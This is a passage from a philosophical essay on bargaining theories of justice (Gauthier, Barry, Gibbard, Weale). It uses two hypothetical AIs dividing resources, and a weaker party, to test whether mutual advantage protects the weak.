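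Good arguments for a solution also don't show that real parties would follow it. Many divisions can be stable if each side expects the other to hold out for them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms tested this with simulated populations in which each member always claimed one third, half or two thirds of a good. If two claims added up to more than the whole, both claimants got nothing. The more successful strategies spread. According to the encyclopedia's notes, everyone ended up claiming half in 62% of 10,000 trials. Most of the remaining populations settled into a mixture of modest and greedy claimants. This helps to explain how equal division could become common without anyone aiming at fairness. But Skyrms's claimants had equal positions, so the simulation does not show what happens when one can hurt the other more. And the mixture would hardly have been fairer if it had emerged more often.

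Even if a theory correctly predicted that A and B would sign at 58-42, we would need another premise to infer that the deal was just: that just terms are whatever rational parties would accept from that starting point. Contractarians have a reason to want this premise. The encyclopedia's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes their project as deriving moral reasons from non-moral ones, so that even someone who doubts morality has a reason to comply. An award that ignores power may give a strong party no such reason.

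But that argument supports terms that people will keep, and a weak party can have good reason to keep unfair terms. A contractarian who adopts the premise without restriction has to accept that the drummer may fairly play every night. To avoid that result, he has to limit what can count as the disagreement point and justify the limit without assuming that the drummer's terms are unfair.

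## Gauthier's theory of morality as rational agreement, 1986

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that people who care only about their own aims still have reason to accept moral limits on how they pursue them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that any system of moral constraints must be justified to the people it applies to in a way each of them can endorse by their own reasoning. He therefore could not rely on sympathy or on the equal worth of persons, because someone who lacked that sympathy or denied that equality would have no reason to accept the argument. His bargainers take no interest in one another's interests, an assumption he called "non-tuism". Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, explains that Gauthier left altruism out because people disagree about whether it exists, and that he did not offer the assumption as a theory of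 human psychology.

Gauthier had to explain what terms such people would agree on, why they would keep to those terms when cheating would benefit them more, and where their bargaining should start. Unlike the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, they know their talents, holdings and strength, so A would bargain knowing that it would probably win a war.

### Which terms to agree on

In Gauthier's account of bargaining, each party first claims the most it could get without leaving anyone else worse off than they would be with no agreement. The parties cannot all have what they claim, so they have to make concessions. He measures each concession as a fraction of what that party stood to gain:

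relative concession = (claim − share received) ÷ (claim − disagreement payoff)

A party that gets everything it claimed has a relative concession of 0, and a party that gets no more than it would have had without agreement has a relative concession of 1. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, is to choose the outcome in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. The idea is that a party will accept its own concession if it looks reasonable next to the others', but will resist giving up a larger part of its possible gain than anyone needs to. Koons (1994) describes the same rule as maximising the smallest relative benefit any participant receives.

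If the disagreement point is war, A starts from 48 units and B from 32. A can claim up to 68 of the 100 units, which would leave B with its 32, and B can claim up to 52. At 58-42, each concedes 10 of the 20 units it could have gained, a relative concession of one half. Any other division would make one of them concede more than half. If the disagreement point is peaceful separation, each starts from 45 and can claim up to 55. The rule then gives 50-50, and each side's relative concession is again one half.

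Nash's rule gives the same results, because A and B can transfer units one for one and value every unit equally. The two rules differ in other cases, such as that of Braithwaite's musicians when the disagreement point is both men playing at once. Luke starts from 0 points and could hope for 30, while Matthew starts from 4 and could hope for 36. Under Gauthier's rule, each gets about 68% of his possible gain, so Luke plays on 4 of every 11 evenings. This is about 16 evenings in 43, compared with 3 in 43 under Nash's rule and 17 in 43 under Braithwaite's. Gauthier's rule compares only fractions of each man's own possible gain, so it does not need Braithwaite's doubtful common unit.

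A drawback of Gauthier's rule is that options nobody would choose can affect the outcome. For two parties, the rule is equivalent to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which drops Nash's condition about irrelevant alternatives. Luke's share depends on the 30 points he would get by playing every evening, though nobody expects him to get them. If a noise rule let him play on at most half the evenings, he would have to lower his claim and would end up with fewer than 4 evenings in 11, even though the noise rule would still allow him 4.

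Gauthier later replaced minimax relative concession with a related principle and stopped treating the problem as one of bargaining. For A and B, though, the rule matters less than the baseline. If the baseline is war, the rule preserves A's threat advantage.

### Why keep the agreement

Even if A and B agree on fair terms, they face the Foole's question of why either should keep them when it could gain more by breaking them. Suppose they agree to 50-50, but each can secretly hold back its part of the work. If only one cheats, it gets 60 units and the other gets 30. If both cheat, they are back at 45 each. Whatever B does, A gets more by cheating, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both therefore cheat and get 45 when both could have had 50.

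Hobbes answered the Foole by appealing to a sovereign's punishments and to everyone's need for allies. Gauthier instead argued that it is rational to change from a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever best serves her own aims, into a constrained maximiser, who is willing to play her part in a joint plan even when she could gain by cheating. A constrained maximiser cooperates if the plan would benefit her and is close to what minimax relative concession recommends, and if she expects to do better than she would if everyone acted separately. The last condition protects her from known cheats, because she treats a straightforward maximiser as a straightforward maximiser would treat her.

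A person who keeps agreements only because she fears punishment or a bad reputation is still a straightforward maximiser in Gauthier's sense. A constrained maximiser would keep a fair agreement even if the other party had already done their part, nobody would find out about a breach and the two would never meet again.

*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) explains that Gauthier first considers an ideal case in which agents are transparent, so everyone can see an agent's disposition and act on it. Constrained maximisers will cooperate with her only if she is one too, so a straightforward maximiser never gets the chance to exploit them. For this case, Gauthier therefore rejects the argument that she should be a straightforward maximiser because she would get more by cheating whatever other people do.

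### How well the agents must read each other

Gauthier thought that real people are "translucent" rather than transparent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly. Whether constrained maximisation is advantageous depends on how good these judgements are. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, q the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward maximiser and gets exploited, and r the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

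We can set the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the payoff for being the victim at 0. Between them lie c, the payoff when both cooperate, and the smaller n, the payoff when neither does. An agent who meets one randomly chosen partner can then expect:

- as a constrained maximiser, n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn
- as a straightforward maximiser, n + rq(1 − n)

Both agents have n to fall back on. The constrained maximiser adds the gains from successful cooperation and loses something when a cheat deceives her. The straightforward maximiser adds only the gains from deceiving others. Constrained maximisation pays better if

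p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/[r(c − n)]

The first term on the right compares the gain from successful cheating with the gain from cooperation. The second reflects the danger of meeting cheats, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. If the four payoffs are evenly spaced, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. In a population divided equally between the two types, p must be more than three times q.

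To see how demanding this is, suppose that each agent reads any other correctly with the same probability, and that two agents' readings of each other are independent. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other only if both read correctly, so p is the square of that probability. A cheat exploits a constrained maximiser whenever she misreads him, so q is the probability of a misreading.

| Accuracy of each reading | p | q | p/q | Share of constrained maximisers needed |
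|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1.6 | No share is enough |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.10 | 8.1 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 98 | 1% |

As recognition becomes perfect, q falls to zero and the condition holds however few constrained maximisers there are. Constrained maximisers then cooperate whenever they meet each other and are never exploited, while straightforward maximisers always get n. AIs that can read each other's code might come closer to perfect recognition than people do.

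The condition is harder to meet when cooperation adds little. In the example of A and B, an agent gets 60 from cheating a cooperative partner, 50 from mutual cooperation, 45 from mutual cheating and 30 from being cheated, so p/q must exceed 3/r. Even if everyone else were a constrained maximiser, p would have to be more than three times q, because cooperating adds only 5 units to the 45 that an agent gets without cooperation, while deceiving a partner adds 15.

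The calculation also ignores cases in which one constrained maximiser correctly recognises another and cooperates, but the other mistakes her for a cheat and defects. It treats every failure of mutual recognition as if both declined to cooperate. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* refines the model to allow for this accidental exploitation. In the table's example, these one-sided errors help Gauthier's argument a little. The winner gets 1 and the victim gets 0, so their average is 1/2, which is higher than the 1/3 each would get if neither cooperated. At 80% accuracy, the required share falls from 45% to 33%.

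Franssen's main, more serious objection argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers, not to rational agents choosing their dispositions at the same time. In the calculation, r is a fixed fact about the population. But if A and B are the only two agents, each one's population is just the other, who is also choosing a disposition. If B is a straightforward maximiser and might deceive A, A does best to be one too, and neither then gains by changing alone. The same is true if both are constrained maximisers who recognise each other well enough. The calculation therefore shows that cooperation can last once it exists, but not that two rational agents would arrive at it. Perfect recognition would make it easier for them to do so, since A would risk nothing by becoming a constrained maximiser first.

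Gauthier's argument also assumes that the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. According to Koons, its central step is that when agents are translucent, a real constrained maximiser is more likely to be taken for one. For a good enough liar, the difference may be too small to matter. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a person's moral protection then depends on how well she can detect cheats, and that a con artist can escape his obligations by becoming more convincing. He also notes a gap in the definition of a constrained maximiser, who cooperates even with people so gullible that they would cooperate with anyone. An agent who cooperated with constrained maximisers but exploited the gullible would do better, and the constrained maximisers would have no reason of their own to shun him.

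In a complete merger, A and B have their chance to cheat when they sign. Constrained maximisation would give them a reason to go through with the rewriting, but only if each could recognise that disposition in the other.

### Where bargaining starts

Gauthier thought that the question of whether people will comply with a bargain also restricts where bargaining can start. His Lockean proviso forbids people to better their own situation by worsening someone else's, though they may worsen another's situation if they must do so to avoid worsening their own. To decide whether A has bettered its own situation or worsened B's, he compares how each fares with how it would have fared in the other's absence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the theory as a bargain between people who start from what each has obtained without making anyone else worse off, and who then apply minimax relative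 concession.

The proviso rules out war as the baseline between A and B if each AI's 45 units exist only because it produced them. Without B, A would have 45. By attacking, A could expect 48, but the extra 3 would come out of what B had made, and B's expectation would fall from 45 to 32. A may not count that gain as its own when bargaining starts. The baseline is therefore peaceful separation, and minimax relative concession gives a 50-50 split. Under the proviso, A loses the 8 units that its military advantage would have added to its share.

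Carlsmith adapts one of Gauthier's own examples to show why a victim might insist on such a rule. Big and Little are on an island that grows ten units of fruit. Big is stronger and takes all of it, then beats Little from time to time to make him grow five more units. Big later notices that both would do better if he promised to stop the beatings and Little promised to keep working willingly. Compared with being beaten, this may be an excellent bargain for Little. Gauthier thinks Little should refuse it and hold out for terms that take as their baseline a situation in which Big had not coerced him. If Little would accept the first offer, Big had a good reason to start beating him, and the proviso removes that reason.

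The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related reason, which is that people must have reached the starting point without coercion if they are to comply with the agreement afterwards. If Little agrees to work only because of the beatings, he has less reason to keep the agreement once Big can no longer resume them. This explains why Gauthier's contractors might prefer a peaceful baseline without first agreeing that coercion is wrong. But the argument is weaker for a complete merger. If B ceases to exist when it signs, it cannot later break the agreement because it resents the terms, so A does not need to offer a fairer share to secure B's lasting compliance.

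Gauthier also excludes pure threats, in which a party would harm itself in order to harm the other. His first reason is that a rational party would not carry out such a threat when the time came. Carlsmith finds this odd in a theory whose agents can bind themselves to keep agreements, since they could presumably bind themselves to threats as well. He is more sympathetic to Gauthier's second reason, which is that carrying out a threat makes both sides worse off, so both might prefer to commit beforehand not to make any.

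That does not establish the proviso itself. Little can commit himself to refusing any deal that rewards the beatings, but Big can equally commit himself to refusing any deal that doesn't. Either commitment still allows terms that would leave both better off than they are now. Carlsmith therefore asks why rational agents would settle on the proviso rather than a rule that favoured Big. Gauthier appeals to impartiality, arguing that the proviso best balances freedom to benefit oneself against protection from being taken advantage of. But a strong and self-interested party might not want that balance. According to the encyclopedia, the general difficulty is that if contractarians need a moral rule to make the starting point fair, it becomes unclear what the agreement itself contributes. They can reply that a fair starting point follows from rationality or from strategic considerations, but critics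 doubt that rationality alone is enough to establish one.

### What the proviso permits and whom it protects

The proviso is weaker than a ban on harming others. Rawls's drummer, for example, does not care whether his neighbour plays the violin. He would drum every night if the neighbour did not exist, so he gains nothing from the neighbour's presence. Read literally, the proviso seems to allow him to keep drumming while they have no agreement. If so, Gauthier has excluded the robber's advantage but not the noisy neighbour's, though Rawls objected to both.

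Comparing how people fare with how they would have fared in each other's absence also causes a problem in the case of Alexander's AIs. If the thumbtack AI had never existed, the paperclip AI might eventually have taken the whole universe, including Andromeda. It could then claim that it conquered its rival only to avoid a loss. Carlsmith raises a similar worry about his island. If the island would have grown twenty units of fruit for Big alone, it is no longer clear that Big's coercion breaks the proviso, since even with Little's forced labour Big has less than he would have had without Little. The proviso protects what B makes much more clearly than the raw matter B occupies.

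The proviso may also fail to protect a party that is much weaker than its rival. Suppose A's chance of victory rises from 60% to 70%. War is then worth 56 units to A, so A no longer has any reason to sign the 50-50 division that follows from the proviso. If B holds out for fair terms, it gets a war worth 24 units to it. Gauthier allows that in such cases the weaker party should accept worse terms, which he calls acquiescence to distinguish it from compliance with a fair agreement. He admits that groups with superior technology will often be able to force such terms on others. In arguing for the proviso, he assumes that the parties are equally rational, and he regards a large technological lead as a kind of superior rationality. Carlsmith finds this a strange concession, since relations between people with unequal technology seem to be among the things a morality should govern. A superintelligence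 dealing with humans would have an extreme lead of this kind.

H has even less protection. On Carlsmith's reading, the proviso applies only between agents who intend to cooperate. A and B have nothing to gain by cooperating with H, so they can take its 2 units without spoiling any future bargain. Gauthier acknowledged this implication in a sentence that Eggers quotes, writing that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

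Eggers explains that such beings fall outside the agreement because they lack the power to help or harm the other parties, not merely because they cannot speak or sign. Gauthier's contract is hypothetical, so we could ask what an infant or a horse would agree to if it could. Eggers thinks that rationality matters mostly because a being that cannot control its behaviour has nothing reliable to offer. Non-tuism makes the exclusion stricter. If A cared about H, it might insist on 2 units for H in its bargain with B, but Gauthier's contractors bargain without such concerns.

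### Rational dispositions and rational acts

Even between parties who can benefit each other, Gauthier has to show that it is rational to act as a constrained maximiser, not just to become one. Parfit (2001) notes that Gauthier concedes that a moral act may be worse for the person who performs it, and that she may know this. Gauthier still calls the act rational because he thinks people should aim to benefit themselves through their dispositions rather than through each separate act. He holds that if a disposition can be expected to benefit her, acting on it is rational too.

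Carlsmith tests this step by imagining an eccentric who offers you ten million dollars to press a button. Pressing it will make you disposed, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" with enough enthusiasm. Pressing the button is clearly rational. But suppose you already have the money when your roommate solves part of a jigsaw puzzle and shouts the word. Carlsmith leans towards thinking that tearing out your hair would not be rational, although acquiring the disposition was.

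Gauthier's cases differ from this one in a way that Carlsmith recognises. The eccentric pays for the button press, whatever happens later. A constrained maximiser benefits because other people can tell that she will keep her word, so the benefit depends on what she would do. Parfit's hitchhiker is a closer comparison. In this thought experiment, a driver who can read faces will rescue a man stranded in a desert only if the man would pay once he reached the city, where he will no longer need the driver. Carlsmith says he would be happy to pay and doesn't much mind whether we call this rational. The button example shows that a useful disposition does not justify every act it leads to, but not that a constrained maximiser should cheat.

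### A bargain nobody made

Carlsmith thinks a bigger problem with the bargain is that Gauthier asks people to keep terms they would have agreed to in a situation they were never in. Suppose you foolishly refused to press the button that would have given you money and made you disposed to tear out your hair. It would be absurd to tear out your hair now because pressing the button would once have been rational. For almost any act, we can invent a situation in which someone would have had good reason to commit to it. If Gauthier thinks that one hypothetical bargain gives us reasons and the others don't, he has to explain why.

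Eggers argues that contractarians do not treat the hypothetical agreement as a promise, so it does not matter that nobody made one. They use the agreement to work out which rules serve each person's interests, and those interests are the reason to follow the rules. This answers an objection about promises, but Carlsmith is asking about the interests. A self-interested person may benefit from cooperating with the people around her without benefiting from the exact terms that Gauthier's bargainers would choose. In 2013, Gauthier replied that following those terms makes society as much like a voluntary association as possible. Carlsmith agrees that this is attractive, but an egoist need not want to live in a voluntary association, and Gauthier had promised to give even an egoist a reason to follow the terms.

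Two AIs that really negotiated a merger would avoid part of this objection, because they would be keeping an agreement they had made. But A would be able to attack during the negotiation, and to get from 58-42 to 50-50, Gauthier has to persuade A to bargain as if it could not. A can ask why it should accept the terms of an imaginary peaceful negotiation when it is taking part in a real one. The proviso is supposed to give A a reason, so the case for equal terms depends on Gauthier's justification of the proviso.

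### The wrong reason not to do harm

Another of Carlsmith's objections would apply even if Gauthier's argument worked. An egoist might find a homeless man asleep in an alley, beat him up for fun and get away with it. If the man counts as a party to the bargain, Gauthier can say that the egoist acted irrationally, because the man would have insisted on a rule against such attacks and the egoist does better overall as someone who keeps such rules. But this makes the attack a complicated mistake about the egoist's own interests, like failing to save for retirement. The man's suffering matters only because it helps explain why he would have bargained for the rule, whereas most people who had attacked him would feel guilty about what they had done to him.

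The same reasoning would apply to parties that cannot suffer. Carlsmith imagines a system with no conscious experience that is useful to cooperate with and strongly prefers that nobody bring gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. If the system has enough to offer, Gauthier's theory gives people the same kind of reason to respect this preference as it gives them not to beat the homeless man. Two unconscious superintelligences could therefore owe justice to each other but not to a conscious H.

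Carlsmith once considered this objection more or less decisive, but he has become less sure. He is sympathetic to subjectivism, the view that what people have reason to do depends ultimately on what they care about. Ordinary subjectivists can tell someone who cares about the homeless man to be kind to him, but they can't give a reason to a paperclip maximiser that doesn't care. Gauthier at least looks for a reason that would apply to both. Any such reason will have to involve paperclips at some point, so it is hardly fair to object that it isn't purely about the man. Carlsmith also grants that people often experience morality as a burden they would prefer to avoid, much as Gauthier's theory implies.

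Gauthier suggests that people who benefit from a fair arrangement naturally come to care about their partners, especially when they do something together that none of them could do alone, such as playing in an orchestra. Carlsmith finds this appealing but notes that it depends on human psychology, since a paperclip maximiser might cooperate for a billion years without developing any affection for its partner.

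Carlsmith also thinks that agents of roughly this kind could avoid a great deal of waste. If they recognised each other, they could reach a reasonably fair and efficient outcome without fighting, posturing or elaborate guarantees, which might help to prevent wars. He believes that reputation and reciprocity play a larger part in everyday moral life than philosophers usually admit. But he would rather call this cooperation than morality, because it offers so little to anyone too weak to be a useful partner. He worries that philosophers who hope to derive familiar moral rules from rational self-interest will misjudge how advanced AI systems would treat much weaker people.

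## Barry's case for impartiality and Gauthier's reply, 1989 to 1998

Gauthier had to persuade a strong party to bargain as if it were not strong, by appealing only to that party's own aims. Brian Barry thought that no such argument could succeed and that a theory of justice did not need one. He explained why in *Theories of Justice* (1989) and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), the first two volumes of an unfinished treatise on social justice.

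In the earlier volume, Barry compared only mutual advantage and impartiality. According to *Brian Michael Barry*, by the political theorist Albert Weale, Barry treated both as ways of describing a choice, in which the just terms are those that free and rational people would agree on in a situation the theory specifies. People in that situation can use their bargaining power to get better terms under mutual advantage, but not under impartiality. Barry was sorting ideas more than authors, since he found traces of both in Hume and in Rawls.

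By 1995 Barry had added reciprocity to the conceptions of justice he compared. Cross explains that Barry now asked of each conception why people would behave justly, what makes a set of rules just, and how those two answers fit together. Barry held that a theory without a good account of how they fit together is internally inconsistent.

| Conception | Why people would be just | What makes terms just | How Barry judged the fit |
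|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual advantage | They want to advance their own ends | Everyone does better than without agreement | The same ends give people reason to cheat |
| Reciprocity | They want to be fair to those who are fair to them | Everyone does better than without agreement | Such terms can be unfair, so a wish to be fair does not support them |
| Impartiality | They want to act in ways they can justify to others | No one could reasonably reject them | The motive supports the terms |

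The ends in the first row need not be selfish. Castiglione's *The logic of social cooperation for mutual advantage* quotes Barry as writing that people under mutual advantage keep up the "single-minded pursuit of their ends", whether or not those ends are self-interested. A paperclip maximiser fits this description even though its goal is not self-interested.

Barry was willing to call mutual advantage a kind of justice because it restrains people. The philosopher Kai Nielsen disagreed, arguing in 1994 that appeals to mutual advantage can at best give a rational amoralist a motive, and cannot show what justice is.

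### When domination pays

According to Lister, Barry rejected mutual advantage mainly because, where power is very unequal, the strong can dominate the weak instead of cooperating with them. Requiring that both sides gain from cooperation then permits rules that seem deeply unjust.

Suppose A could conquer B with little loss and force it to work. Forced labour is less productive, so together they would make 85 units instead of 100. A would keep 80 and leave B with 5. An agreement would avoid that loss of 15 units, and Nash's rule would give A 87.5 and B 12.5. B would still be working almost entirely for A, but both would gain compared with conquest, so the arrangement would be just on the simplest version of mutual advantage. If B worked as productively under force as it did willingly, an agreement would create no surplus to share, and A would have no reason to make one.

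Gauthier's proviso would rule out conquest as a starting point. But he conceded that a party with a large technological lead could often impose worse terms, so the proviso is least effective in the cases that worried Barry most.

Barry also objected that mutual advantage carries existing inequalities into the agreement. Weale's memoir notes that this problem is especially serious between generations, because later generations have nothing to offer earlier ones, and that everyone who cannot contribute faces the same difficulty.

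The argument from domination depends on our already believing that B's treatment is unjust. Hobbes would deny that it is unjust, since B preferred the terms to the alternative. Hume might call the treatment cruel and say that justice did not apply. Barry shows that their theories have implications that will trouble most readers, but this argument does not show that Hobbes and Hume contradict themselves, as his arguments about stability and motive were meant to do.

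### When power shifts and when cheating pays

Terms based on the balance of power lose their support when that balance shifts. Suppose A and B agreed to a 58-42 split because A had a 60% chance of winning a war. If the odds reverse, B can expect 48 units from war, so it has no reason to accept 42. Matravers (2015), in *Justice and Constructivism*, adds that very unequal terms cause resentment, and that people who do badly under them will look for a chance to renegotiate or renege. A merger might avoid this problem if neither party survived to renegotiate or renege.

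Impartial terms are not necessarily safer when everyone is self-interested. With the costs of war used so far, the 58-42 division holds as long as A's chance of victory stays between 47.5% and 72.5%, and an equal division holds between 37.5% and 62.5%. Both ranges span 25 percentage points, but they are centred on different chances of victory. An equal division lasts longer only if people also have some reason to keep it when the balance of power turns in their favour. Matravers points out that very unequal terms can also last if the people at the bottom never become strong enough to disrupt them.

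Barry's remaining objection, the Foole's, applies even if power never shifts. People who accepted the rules only to advance their own ends will look for ways to cheat without getting caught. As Castiglione reports, Barry thought this gives mutual advantage the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

He thought impartiality has the structure of an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In the earlier example, each AI gets 50 units if both keep their agreement and 60 if it alone cheats. Suppose each AI dislikes cheating a partner who keeps the agreement as much as it dislikes losing 15 units. Cheating would then be worth only 45 to it, less than the 50 it gets by cooperating, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep.

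This does not remove the need for trust. If B cheats, an honest A gets only 30, compared with 45 if A cheats too, so in this example A should cooperate only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to cooperate. Lister makes a similar point about large societies, where even people committed to sharing fairly may need public rules and the threat of coercion because they cannot otherwise be sure what everyone else will do.

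### What no one could reasonably reject

Barry's positive theory combines Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection with the desire to act in ways one can justify to others.

Cross identifies three ideas behind the test. People are moral equals. Anyone who proposes an unequal distribution must be able to justify it to those who would get least. And telling people who do badly that others are doing very well does not justify the distribution. If a policy benefits 95% of the population at the expense of the other 5%, the 5% can still object, even if the total benefit is enormous.

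This is also why Barry rejected Rawls's veil of ignorance. He thought that people who do not know their own circumstances cannot reach a real agreement. Someone behind the veil might accept the policy as a reasonable gamble, since she would have only a 5% chance of losing. In Barry's version, the losers know they are losing, so the others have to answer their objection.

Weale's memoir lists the main grounds on which Barry thought people could veto an arrangement. They could refuse one that left them in absolute deprivation or too far behind others, as when a state establishes one religion over the rest. They could also refuse one that stopped governments from raising taxes for public goods.

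The religious example is typical of the 1995 book. Barry thought that nobody can be certain enough of a view about the good life to justify imposing it on others, so a constitution must not favour any such view. Under a fair constitution, people may campaign and vote for whatever they believe in. He imagined a referendum on a dam that would wipe out the snail-darter, a rare fish. If the dam's supporters win fairly, a conservationist can think the result terrible without thinking it unjust.

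The theory also leaves people free to be partial in their private lives. Barry wanted impartiality in the rules of a society, and he thought people choosing those rules could reasonably reject any that left them too little discretion. Parents may favor their own children, and nobody has to choose friends impartially.

How people would decide what is reasonable is less clear. The memoir describes two methods that Barry considered. One is to ask directly whether there are practices nobody could reasonably accept, which rules out slavery and apartheid but doesn't settle much else. The other is to look at real societies that come close to what he called the "circumstances of impartiality". In these societies, every section of the population has political representation, and people debate public questions openly, have some sense of one another's needs, and accept a reasonable objection whoever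 makes it. We can study such societies, but to recognise one we already need some idea of what makes an objection reasonable.

Critics pressed this point in Kelly's *Impartiality, Neutrality and Justice* (1998), a collection of essays on Barry's book with a reply from him. According to Cross, Richard Arneson complained that the test amounts to telling people to follow whatever moral rules have the best moral reasons behind them. Weale thought the imaginary agreement added nothing to the moral ideas Barry had used to set it up. Barry replied that his theory simply attributes a common standard of reasonableness to the parties. He also regarded their agreement as a way of organising an argument we could make without it.

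Cross is more sympathetic than Arneson. If the parties want to agree, and none insists that their own view of the good life should win, they have far less to disagree about. This seems right for religious freedom. It helps less with shares of income, where two people may both want a fair agreement but disagree about how much extra a productive worker should get. Another common complaint is that people in different cultures find different things reasonable. Keith Dowding, in *The Role of Political Argument in Justice as Impartiality* (2015), answers that Barry's theory is universal in one sense and compatible with a weak form of relativism in another.

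The theory also depends on people having the desire that Barry describes. Diemut Bubeck, another contributor to the 1998 collection, argued that it would work only among people who already restrain themselves for moral, ethical or religious reasons. Matravers wrote there that impartiality can be defended against mutual advantage only with a substantial commitment to human equality. Barry accepted that he was showing people what follows if they believe in equality. He thought it absurd to demand that a theory of justice "pick people up by the scruff of the neck" and make them just regardless of what they want. Gauthier had tried to do something close to that. Barry has no argument that would persuade a paperclip maximiser that does not care about justifying itself, and he would not have considered this a fault in his theory.

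### Gibbard and the case for reciprocity

The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued in 1991 that Barry's original two theories left out reciprocity, an intermediate possibility. Under reciprocity, people can pursue their own aims within limits set by a commitment to treat well those who treat them well. Lister describes this commitment as principled rather than strategic.

Gibbard attributed this view to Rawls, and Rawls's later work partly supports this attribution. Under Rawls's difference principle, inequalities of income and wealth must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Otsuka points out that Rawls called this "essentially a principle of reciprocity" and gave reciprocity a prominent place in his final defence of it.

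Barry had two answers, one stronger than the other. The one in the table is that mutual advantage can produce unfair terms, which people who want to be fair have no reason to support. This answer succeeds only if reciprocity must use the same test as mutual advantage. Gibbard's agents could insist on a fair baseline, and A might then refuse to take 87.5 units because the offer rested on conquest.

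Barry's other answer, as Lister reports it, was that even with a fair baseline, reciprocity still means returning like for like, so it can exclude people who cannot benefit others. The 1997 review in Times Higher Education describes his contrasting view that impartial concern for others does not depend on whether we need them.

Lister defends reciprocity by explaining why a duty to share fairly might depend on what other people do. He thinks the purpose of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals, and one person cannot create that relationship alone, however generous she is. She must still refrain from murdering or torturing people who would not show her the same restraint, and save someone from drowning if she can do so with little effort or risk, because more than the relationship is at stake in those cases. Lister therefore makes only part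 of justice conditional on what others do. His account also lets him distinguish people who will not reciprocate from people who cannot.

Nielsen thought that reciprocity was either too vague to be useful or no different from mutual advantage. Wolff's *Rational, Fair, and Reasonable* illustrates the vagueness with an anecdote. When Wolff arrived in the United States in 1985, a journalist told him that a new mood of "reciprocity" was sweeping the country. Wolff expected to hear about companies giving shares to ordinary employees, but the journalist meant making people on welfare do community service. Both policies match benefits to burdens, but they help very different people.

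Gibbard's view therefore needs a standard for what counts as treating someone well. If the standard is what each side could have gained by bargaining, reciprocity gives the same terms as mutual advantage and adds only a better reason to keep them. If the standard ignores bargaining power, reciprocity takes its terms from impartiality, but each party may owe them to fewer people. This second version is coherent, though Nielsen's dilemma might suggest otherwise. Two AIs that held it would divide their 100 units equally and still have no duty of justice to H.

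### Wolff and Gauthier reply

Jonathan Wolff asked what the three conceptions were competing to do, and whether we should want one of them to win. He preferred to keep all three. He also doubted that a theory of justice has to explain why people would be just. On that view, someone could correctly say which terms are just without showing that anyone had a reason to accept them, and Barry's three questions would be an arbitrary test of a theory.

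Even if a theory has to pass this test, Wolff thought mutual advantage might pass it. Some people will cheat in any society, but this matters only if cheating becomes widespread and keeps growing. Whether that happens is a question of fact, which Barry could not settle by examining the theory.

Cross defends Barry's questions by saying that we expect justice to take us beyond self-interest. A theory must therefore describe just behaviour and also identify a motive that could produce it. But Cross also concludes that mutual advantage could not be justice even if it were perfectly stable, because it only organises the self-interest that justice should overcome. Gauthier could fairly reply that this rules out his theory by definition. The argument about stability is also unnecessary if Cross is right about what justice is for.

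Gauthier contributed an essay, "Mutual Advantage and Impartiality", to the 1998 collection. As Cross reports it, he argued that Barry had misunderstood what people gain by pursuing their own interests over a lifetime. He relied again on the idea that the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy, and concluded that self-interest itself limits cheating.

This is close to the case for constrained maximisation, and a skilful liar is as much of a problem for it. Cross thinks it is an open question whether enough people would find honesty in their interest.

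Cross also finds it odd to decide what justice is by this question. If mutual advantage fails because people would cheat, Barry seems to make justice depend on what works, and that standard could count against impartiality too. Barry's rules would also collapse in a population where few people cared about justifying themselves to others, and a strong police force might make Gauthier's more stable.

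Barry could answer that his objection concerned consistency. The motive that impartiality requires gives people a reason to keep the terms, while the motive that mutual advantage assumes gives them a reason to break the terms whenever they can do so safely. This is a better argument than a prediction about crime rates, but Barry must still show that Gauthier's constrained maximisers have really changed motive, or that they would not do as well as Gauthier claimed. Either way, the disagreement is about whether it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

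Gauthier also moved somewhat towards his critics. Weale (2015), in *Just Returns?*, says that in the 1998 essay Gauthier accepted an argument from stability: prudent people can have a motive for justice because they want an agreement that is legitimate and lasting. A strong party might then ask for less than it could get today because it wants the terms to last. This motive probably wouldn't lead it to accept complete equality, and it would weaken as the strong party became more secure.

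### Can justice combine both?

Weale criticised Barry's theory in 1998 but later tried to reach similarly egalitarian conclusions from mutual advantage. In *Democratic Justice and the Social Contract* (2013), his parties have roughly equal power and prudently look after their own interests. They are not behind a veil of ignorance and have no special desire to justify themselves.

Weale models the agreement on communities that manage a common resource. One member may benefit from secretly taking more than her quota, but she would not benefit from agreeing that everyone may exceed their quotas. He uses such cases to derive equal access to productive capital and a generous welfare state, which he regards as insurance against risks that everyone faces over a lifetime. He does not derive equal incomes, and he would let workers keep more of the returns from scarce skills than Gauthier would.

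Weale brings the two conceptions together by assuming equal power. If A and B had equal chances in a war that destroyed 20 units, each could expect 40 from fighting, and Nash's rule would give them 50 each. An impartial arbitrator would probably recommend the same split, since neither has any other claim to a larger share. When power is unequal, Weale thinks justice requires the strong to treat the weak as if they were equally powerful. He still calls this mutual advantage, but A would have to ignore its real prospects in a war.

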